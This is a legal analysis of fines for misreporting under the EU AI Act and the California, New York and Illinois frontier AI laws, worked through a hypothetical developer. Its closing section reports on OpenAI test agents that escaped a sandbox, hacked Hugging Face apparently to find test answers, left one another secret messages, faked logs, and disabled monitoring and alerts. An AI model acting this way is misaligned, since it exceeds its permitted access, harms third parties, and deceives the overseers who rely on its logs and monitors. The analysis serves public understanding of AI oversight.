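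The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, complicated this division. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and for certain regulated products. For the systems it supervises, the office uses the scale of fines in Article 99 rather than the one in Article 101, so it has to apply different maximums to the same company.

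| What the company does | Rule | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Daily payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the Commission a false answer about its model | Article 101 | 3 percent or €15 million | No clear power |
| Ignores the Commission's request for information about its model | Article 101 | 3 percent or €15 million | No clear power |
| Gives the AI Office a false answer about a system built on its own model | Articles 75c and 99(5) | 1 percent or €7.5 million | Possible if the office asked by formal decision |
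| Ignores the AI Office's formal decision requesting information about such a system | Articles 75c and 99(4) | 3 percent or €15 million | Possible |
| Gives a national authority a false answer | Article 99(5) | 1 percent or €7.5 million | Depends on national law |

Under the new rules, if the AI Office formally demands information about Larkfield's chatbot, Larkfield risks a fine of up to 3 percent for refusing to answer but only 1 percent for lying, even though lying is harder to detect. For questions about the model itself, the maximum fine is the same for refusing and lying.

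The law firm CMS notes that Article 101 stands independently of Article 99 and infers that the Commission could fine a company on top of any penalty under Article 99 if the system concerned is high-risk. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would limit this, because it forbids punishing someone twice for the same offense. Larkfield would have a stronger claim to that protection if it had given one false answer about one test than if it had misreported separately on its model and its chatbot.

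### Can the fines grow by the day?

The Commission probably cannot impose a "periodic penalty payment", the EU term for a sum that grows until a company obeys, on a model provider. Article 101 uses the term once, in the sentence about setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the Commission its power mentions only fines. The procedural rules repeat the term in their provisions on time limits, but rules that implement a law cannot create a penalty that the law lacks.

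The Omnibus created a power to impose periodic penalty payments for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*, the daily payment can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, that is €500,000 a day. At the maximum rate, any company would owe 3 percent of its annual turnover after 219 days. The legislature did not add a similar clause to Article 101, which strengthens the argument that the Commission has no such power over model providers.

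The fine for refusing to answer questions about a model is therefore more predictable in Europe than it would have been under an American court order, where a judge could keep raising the daily fine. The Commission can consider how long the refusal lasted when it sets the fine, but the fine cannot exceed the cap. It could perhaps send a new request and fine the company again for ignoring it.

### From request to decision

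The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue, a formal conversation in which it explains its concerns, but it does not have to. It can also request information or access to a model without first opening proceedings. A company that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm its investigation.

The procedural rules also affect whether a document is late. Time limits start on the working day after the event that triggers them, so if Larkfield's model meets the criterion for systemic risk on a Friday, its two weeks to notify start on Monday. An electronic document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgment, not the day the company sends the document, so an answer that Larkfield uploads late on the last evening could be late. A file that the Commission cannot open, or whose electronic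 signature it cannot verify, counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem.

If the Commission is considering a fine, it can open proceedings. It must then send the company its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected infringement. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives after the deadline. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing.

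After receiving the findings, the company can also ask for every document they cite, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share what they read with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. If a rival had supplied the evidence that Larkfield's report was false, these limits could keep Larkfield from seeing all of it.

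The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, and they require evidence that suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. A developer could challenge this power because it comes from the procedural rules, which Article 101 allows only to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards".

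A company can challenge the fine before the EU courts, normally within two months of learning of the decision. Article 101 gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine rather than only check whether the Commission made a legal error.

The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its penalty decisions on AI systems, including the company's name. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish its fines on model providers, only to inform the AI Board, a body of national representatives, "as appropriate". The Commission could still choose to publish a decision.

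### How long the Commission has to act

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years begin when it stops. This rule is harsher on a company that never reports than on one that reports falsely. A missing notification is probably a continuing infringement, so the five years would not begin until the company filed it. A false answer looks more like a single act, so the five years would begin on the day the company sent it, although the Commission could argue that the infringement lasts until the company corrects the answer.

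Any step in the Commission's investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision. If Larkfield gave a false answer in March 2027 that counted as a single act, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it, or until March 2037 at the latest if it restarted the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

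### Does signing the Code of Practice reduce a fine?

When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account any commitments the company has made under a code of practice or to the Commission during a structured dialogue. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of one such code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

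Signing a code of practice can therefore lower a fine but does not prevent one. Article 101 does not specify the size of the reduction or require that commitments always count in the company's favor. The Commission might reasonably give little credit to a signatory that broke the commitment it was relying on. According to the Omnibus recitals, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law, but providers should still be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

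The code may affect whether the Commission finds an infringement over an incident report. A signatory that reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within the code's two-day deadline can argue strongly that it did not delay unduly. If it takes three weeks, the delay is harder to defend because the signatory had accepted the deadline. The code is less helpful for a late Article 52 notification, because the Commission assesses whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Act already sets a two-week limit for notifications.

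### What changed in August 2026

Model providers have had to submit notifications and incident reports since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not force them to comply or punish them. It gained the powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The procedural rules entered into force eight days later.

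The Commission would struggle to fine a company for a breach that began and ended in the first year. Article 101 did not yet apply then, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights bars penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of an offense. If Larkfield was due to notify a model in November 2025 and did so three months late, it could argue that it owes nothing. If it still had not notified the model in August 2026, the Commission could fine it at least for the period since then.

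Providers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025, according to an August 2026 client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission gives the same date in its FAQ. A company that sells both older and newer models may therefore risk fines only for the newer ones until then.

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay or change Article 101 or the Commission's powers to question model providers and test their models. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the Commission gained its powers. It also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure.

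## What do California, New York and Illinois charge for each violation?

California can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each violation. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Unlike the European Commission's maximum, these caps do not rise with a company's turnover. The most a company could owe therefore depends on how many violations a court counts, and none of the three laws specifies how to count them.

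### California's penalty clause

The clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of four things:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
- makes a statement that the law's ban on false statements forbids
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

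The first category covers the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risks and the framework itself. The law does not define "compliant", but it presumably means that a document contains everything the law lists. If Larkfield published a transparency report on time but left out the results of its risk assessments, it would probably have broken the law.

The fourth category can make a developer's own promises enforceable. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If Larkfield promised in its framework to report every incident within five days and took ten, it would meet California's 15-day deadline but could still owe a penalty.

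The amount must depend on the severity of the violation. The law sets no minimum and lists no factors, so a court could order a few thousand dollars for a summary that arrived a week late. The clause also does not require the state to prove that the company acted willfully or even carelessly. A company that miscounts the days before a deadline has committed a violation, although the amount should be lower because the mistake was innocent.

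Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. The Attorney General may have only one year to sue, because California's general limitation statute sets that limit for penalty suits by the state and SB 53 does not set a longer one. If a court counted the year from the false filing rather than from the day the state discovered it, a company that hid the falsehood for 13 months would escape the penalty.

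### Smaller developers must report but do not face this penalty

In California, a start-up that trains a frontier model and has $300 million in annual revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It also must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not use it against the start-up for breaking any of these rules. New York and Illinois have the same gap.

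The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that their models might one day require another law. Business groups argued that the law should depend on the risk of the model rather than the size of the company, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded their objection in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes.

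The distinction also matters for companies that grow quickly, because the $500 million test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer with $400 million of revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028. If it lied to California in November 2027, the clause would not apply. A small developer in a large corporate group cannot avoid the clause this way, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

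Smaller developers may still be liable under other laws, since all three statutes preserve remedies available elsewhere. California's unfair competition law lets prosecutors sue over business practices that violate another statute, and courts can issue injunctions and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. A smaller developer could object that the legislatures deliberately left it out of the AI statutes' own penalties. Even if the objection failed, $2,500 for one missing incident report would be a small sum for a company able to train a frontier model.

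### Does the ban on false statements cover a false incident report?

All three states prohibit frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their safety frameworks. The ban extends beyond published documents, so it can cover a confidential summary, an email to an official or a newspaper interview.

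The exception for false statements requires the statement to have been both reasonable and made in good faith. If a Larkfield manager told California that no model had evaded monitoring, and believed it, but had never opened the test record, her statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. The ban therefore covers some honest but careless statements, much as the EU's negligence standard does. The laws do not specify who must prove good faith, but courts usually place that burden on the party relying on an exception.

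Whether the ban covers a false incident report depends on what the lie is about. A model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, so a false account of such an incident is almost certainly a statement about that risk.

Other incidents are less clear. Suppose Larkfield loses control of a model, one person is injured, and the company reports a false cause. Larkfield could argue that its report concerned one injury, far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developers' control, and that the report described how Larkfield managed that danger.

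A false date is the hardest case. If Larkfield discovered an incident on March 1, reported it to California on April 10 and claimed to have discovered it on April 1, the lie would hide a missed deadline rather than a danger, so it might not be a statement about catastrophic risk. If the state learned the true date, Larkfield would still owe a penalty for the late report, but perhaps nothing extra for the lie.

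The Attorney General could instead treat a false report as a failure to report the incident "as required". This argument is strongest in Illinois, where the General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer's report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. California and New York require the receiving office to create a reporting mechanism with these items, but they require the developer only to report the incident. A company there could argue that any report filed on time is enough. That would be hard to accept if the report was false about what happened, because the company would not have reported the real incident.

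Whether the Attorney General alleges a false statement or a failure to report could decide a case, because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. If a court treated an honest but mistaken incident report as a failure to report, the company could not rely on the exception. The company would argue that the Attorney General should not be able to avoid the exception by relabeling the mistake, and the statutes do not resolve this.

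### How New York and Illinois differ

New York punishes the same four kinds of violation. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. A developer may argue that someone else caused any harm, but this would seldom help in a misreporting case, because the violation is the bad report itself.

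Illinois uses the same amounts and lets only its Attorney General sue. It adds a fifth kind of violation, failing to get the annual independent audit, which can first occur in 2028. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable. If Larkfield published one report for all three states as a scanned image, it might comply in California and New York but not in Illinois.

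New York and Illinois have a separate penalty for failing to file or correct the disclosure statement, the form that names a large developer's owners and contacts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not have to go to court. It can also collect a developer's unpaid share of the office's running costs, which the law divides among large frontier developers. Illinois gives its emergency management agency the same powers.

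A company that operated without a statement for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 in daily penalties in each state. The daily penalties would reach $1 million after 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. They are in addition to any other penalty. Because the law requires companies to transmit the disclosure statement, the Attorney General could also sue for up to $1 million.

A drafting error could complicate enforcement of the daily penalty. In both states, the penalty applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but neither law defines that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably conclude that the legislature meant a large frontier developer's model, since only those developers have to file the statement.

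In New York and Illinois, the only penalty that expressly grows by the day applies to a form about ownership and contacts. Incident reports and risk summaries carry no comparable daily penalty, even when a developer withholds information about a dangerous model.

New York could make its law stricter without new legislation. The department's office can adopt rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. Each new required document would create another way to violate the law. The office could also explain what makes a document compliant, but it is less clear whether the office could decide how courts should count violations in the Attorney General's lawsuits.

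### How the caps fell during drafting

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047 of 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. They would have applied to violations that led to death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions and punitive damages.

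Governor Newsom vetoed that bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, but he also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

SB 53 originally set several tiers of penalties depending on the violation, with a maximum of $10 million. Amendments in early September 2025 replaced these with a single $1 million cap. They also added a good-faith exception, removed independent audits and limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's authors had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, and called the resulting enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's.

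The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still argued that $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and would punish companies that had acted in good faith. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty, and they wanted enforcement limited to material failures. They also complained that a company might not know all the facts 15 days after discovering an incident.

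The legislature did not add the 60-day period. It would have been a poor rule for incidents, because a company could have hidden one until the state found out, then filed within 60 days and paid nothing. It could have suited a report with a missing page, but the severity requirement already lets a court treat a paperwork error leniently. The objection about unknown facts is also weaker than it sounds, because the first report needs only a short, plain description and the company can amend it later.

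Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported SB 53, argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A legal duty backed by monetary penalties would apply to all of them. This argument supports having a penalty, but Anthropic's letter to the committee did not ask for a particular amount. A cap that companies can easily afford would do less to protect honest developers from less honest competitors.

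New York also made an equally large cut. The legislature's original RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendments reduced these caps by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* mentions reports that Governor Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, as in California, so the higher cap for later violations looks like a compromise.

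New York more likely lowered its penalties for consistency with California than because the original bill was vague. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the cut as bringing New York's penalties closer to California's. Hochul did complain in her signing memorandum, quoted in a later Davis Wright Tremaine note, that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a reason to rewrite the duties, but it does not by itself explain why a clearer duty should carry a lower penalty.

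The higher caps would also have applied to more serious conduct. The original New York law prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendments removed that prohibition (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A maximum of $10 million may have seemed appropriate for releasing a dangerous model but too high for filing a poor report about one, though this argument is less convincing if the report concealed the danger.

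Illinois passed its law after the other two states had settled on lower amounts. The main industry objection reported by the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, was to the audits. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the California bill, said private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the newspaper reported, and only five senators voted against it.

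### How many violations did Larkfield commit?

Suppose Larkfield discovers a critical safety incident in 2027 and reports it to each of the three states 40 days after that state's deadline. That year, it also writes the same sentence in one transparency report and two quarterly summaries, saying that its internal models have never evaded monitoring. The sentence is false and material, and the company has no good-faith defense.

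The late report is at least one violation, because the laws punish a failure to report "as required" and the deadline is one of the requirements. It would not be enough for Larkfield to argue that a late report is still a report.

Violations from the false sentence are harder to count. Larkfield would say that it made one false statement and copied it twice. The Attorney General would say that the company made a new statement each time it issued a document, which makes three violations. The Attorney General could also argue for six, because each document violates the law once by containing a false statement and again because a false document is not compliant.

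The most aggressive argument would be that Larkfield committed a new violation on each of the 40 days that the incident report was late.

The New York and Illinois laws do not define a "subsequent" violation. The term could cover every violation after the first, including those in the same lawsuit, or only violations that occur after a court has penalized the company. Under the second reading, each violation in Larkfield's first case would have a cap of $1 million. That reading is harder to argue in Illinois, because its law sets the $1 million cap for "the first violation", which suggests that there can be only one.

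The table shows the maximum penalty under each reading. The amounts for New York and Illinois are for each state separately.

| How the court counts | Violations | California | New York or Illinois, if the higher cap requires an earlier penalty | New York or Illinois, if the higher cap applies to every violation after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One late report and one repeated falsehood | 2 | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
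| One late report and one falsehood in each document | 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| One late report, with each false document counted twice | 7 | $7 million | $7 million | $19 million |
| One violation for each day of delay and one falsehood in each document | 43 | $43 million | $43 million | $127 million |

Counting four violations fits the wording best, because each document is a separate legal duty with its own date, and Larkfield could have told the truth each time. For four violations, the three states together could seek between $12 million and $24 million, since each can punish the breach of its own law. These are maximums, and a court could order much less if it considered the violations minor.

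Counting each document twice is possible but less persuasive. The penalty clauses list the kinds of violation as alternatives, which suggests the legislatures wanted to cover different failures rather than charge twice for the same one.

Counting each day as a separate violation has the weakest legal support. New York and Illinois included "for each day" in the penalty for disclosure statements but left it out of the penalty for incident reports, and courts normally assume that such a difference is intentional. California's law has no daily penalty. If a court rejected the daily count, a report 40 days late would have the same maximum penalty as one a day late, although the longer delay would be evidence of greater severity.

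Illinois law requires a developer to report an incident to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Failing to tell either is more naturally counted as one violation, because the law describes a single duty to report to both, though it is arguably two.

None of the three statutes settles how to count violations. California courts applying older consumer protection laws have counted them differently depending on the facts. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state supreme court counted one violation per customer who heard misrepresentations, regardless of how many each customer heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, an appeals court accepted a count based largely on how many misleading documents the company had distributed.

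Both approaches are awkward for AI reports. If a court counted recipients, Larkfield's two false summaries to the Office of Emergency Services might be one violation, because the same office received both. But a transparency report on a public website could have thousands of readers, and at $1 million per reader the maximum penalty would be absurdly high. The older consumer laws capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, so a high count was often the only way to reach a substantial total. A court has less reason to multiply violations when each one can carry a $1 million penalty.

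The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the total. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court told judges to consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. A very large developer could hardly claim it was unable to pay $43 million, but it could argue that the sum was out of proportion to one late report and one false sentence.

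### Could federal law override the state penalties?

Federal pre-emption means a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has decided to displace. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law. An agency would have to persuade a court to block the law, or Congress would have to pass a statute that displaces it.

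Davis Wright Tremaine describes three arguments the federal government could use. The first is that differing state rules burden interstate commerce, because a developer must manage one model everywhere under the strictest rules. California may be more exposed to this argument than New York because its law has no territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The complaint about conflicting rules is also weaker because the three laws are so similar.

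A second argument is that requiring companies to publish safety frameworks violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. This argument is stronger against the publication requirement than against confidential incident reports, since businesses routinely have to report accidents to regulators. It would be weaker still against the ban on false statements, because the Constitution gives little protection to a company that misleads the public about its own product. A court could therefore strike down part of a law and leave other penalties in place. Under both the California and New York laws, the rest of the law survives if a court invalidates one part.

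The third argument, that state laws force models to produce untrue answers, was aimed at rules against bias and has little to do with reporting laws.

An act of Congress would threaten the state penalties more than a court challenge would. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. Such a statute could displace all three laws even if they survived in court. At the end of that month, Cooley wrote that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. Illinois went ahead with its own law that summer, and in July Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws together as a de facto national compliance standard.

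The state of the law in December 2026 is unconfirmed. A federal statute or an injunction since the summer could have suspended some or all of the penalties, including those due to start in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. If Congress has pre-empted the state laws, the wording of the federal statute would determine whether California could still seek penalties for violations already committed in 2026.

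California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If Larkfield built a model for a defense agency under a contract that forbade it to disclose test results, it could argue that it did not have to summarize those results for California. New York's law has no such exception.

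## How have these sanctions been used so far?

As of December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have imposed a penalty for misreporting under any of the five laws, or to have asked a court for one. Most authorities have had little opportunity to do so. New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone until January 1, 2027, and the 2023 executive order produced a single survey and no known prosecution. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only four months.

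California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on November 16, 2026, after the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers. The state relied on older laws rather than SB 53, and its case is mainly about dangerous testing, but much of the dispute concerns what OpenAI told the authorities and the public, and when.

### An early allegation under SB 53

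In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

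The allegation was that OpenAI broke a promise it had made in its framework. SB 53 penalizes this in the same clause as a missing report. If OpenAI had also falsely stated that it was following its framework, the case would involve misreporting too. Each company writes its own framework, and vague wording can protect it because the state must prove what the company promised before it can prove a breach. California has not announced any penalty over the release.

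### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had confined the models to an environment that could reach the internet only through a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

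The public does not know whether OpenAI reported the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include that office. Outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential. Goodwin notes that the office may share them with the legislature but does not have to.

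At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. If he was right, OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the state about it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

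### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four categories of critical safety incident. There are no reports that the attack injured anyone, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth category, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, requires no harm. KQED omits this category when it describes the law as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, but the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) includes it.

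There is good evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs when he spoke.

OpenAI could object that the deception happened during an evaluation. The law's exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, although KQED and Mission Local both describe the law as excluding incidents in evaluations like this one. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and had not told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. The wording therefore favors the state, but a court might still decide that evading controls is a natural part of a hacking test.

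OpenAI would have a better argument on the second condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. It could say that stealing test answers is far from killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The state could answer that agents able to escape, conceal their activity and attack a real company without human direction have demonstrated much of what a far worse attack would require. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in risk is material. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

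Even if the attack was reportable, the state would have to establish when OpenAI discovered it. If the 15 days ran from the company's public announcement, the deadline would have been August 5. The state could argue for an earlier deadline, since OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The company could argue for a later one by saying it did not know about the deception until someone had studied the logs. The outside investigation does not resolve this, because the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident.

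A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to prove that the agents deceived the company and that their behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

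State officials have responded mainly by trying to change the law. On September 18, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like this one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This suggests that he, too, thought the existing duty did not clearly cover them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI asked California on August 22 to strengthen SB 53, but the proposals in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) concern monitoring and security during training and testing, not the reporting threshold or the size of penalties. A wider reporting duty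 would normally apply only to incidents after it took effect.

### What California sued over

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or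 endangered a considerable number of people and that its risks outweighed its social value.

That law covers unlawful practices, so the first claim could in principle include a breach of SB 53, but press accounts of the complaint do not describe one. They describe misleading statements and unauthorized access, not a missing report to the Office of Emergency Services.

The state wants the court to order safer testing, restore money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. Differences between the two laws help explain why Bonta might have preferred the older one.

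| | Unfair Competition Law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| What makes a statement to the public unlawful | It is likely to deceive the public | It is materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's safety framework |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | No general exception | Excuses a false statement |
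| Orders to change business practices | Available | Not in the penalty clause |
| Time limit for penalties | Four years | Probably one year |

The state says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict controls and constant oversight. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta needs to prove that such assurances were likely to deceive people. Under SB 53, he would also have to connect them to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's framework, and the company could argue that it had honestly and reasonably believed them. A claim that OpenAI should have reported the attack would face another obstacle, because a state official had publicly said that no report was due.

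Although the penalty per violation is lower, the total could be higher, depending on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the cap for a single violation of SB 53. But if it counted every person whom a misleading statement reached, as California courts have sometimes done under the older consumer laws, a statement to one million people could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion per defendant. The judge has wide discretion within this range and must consider the seriousness and duration of the misconduct, whether it was willful, and the defendant's assets. If OpenAI later intentionally disobeyed an injunction, the Unfair Competition Law would allow a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing disobedience would count as a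 separate violation.

Bonta could still bring a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI should have reported the attack by August 5, 2026, even a one-year limit on filing would give him until August 2027. He would have a stronger reason to use the law if evidence in the present case showed that OpenAI's own staff had concluded that the attack demonstrated a catastrophic risk.

### Did OpenAI stonewall the investigation?

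Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. A company must answer a subpoena even if SB 53 did not require it to report the original incident, so an incomplete response can itself be misreporting.

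In the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders, according to a CyberScoop report quoted by The Vanguard (2026). The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. NPR reports that this number was higher than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks.

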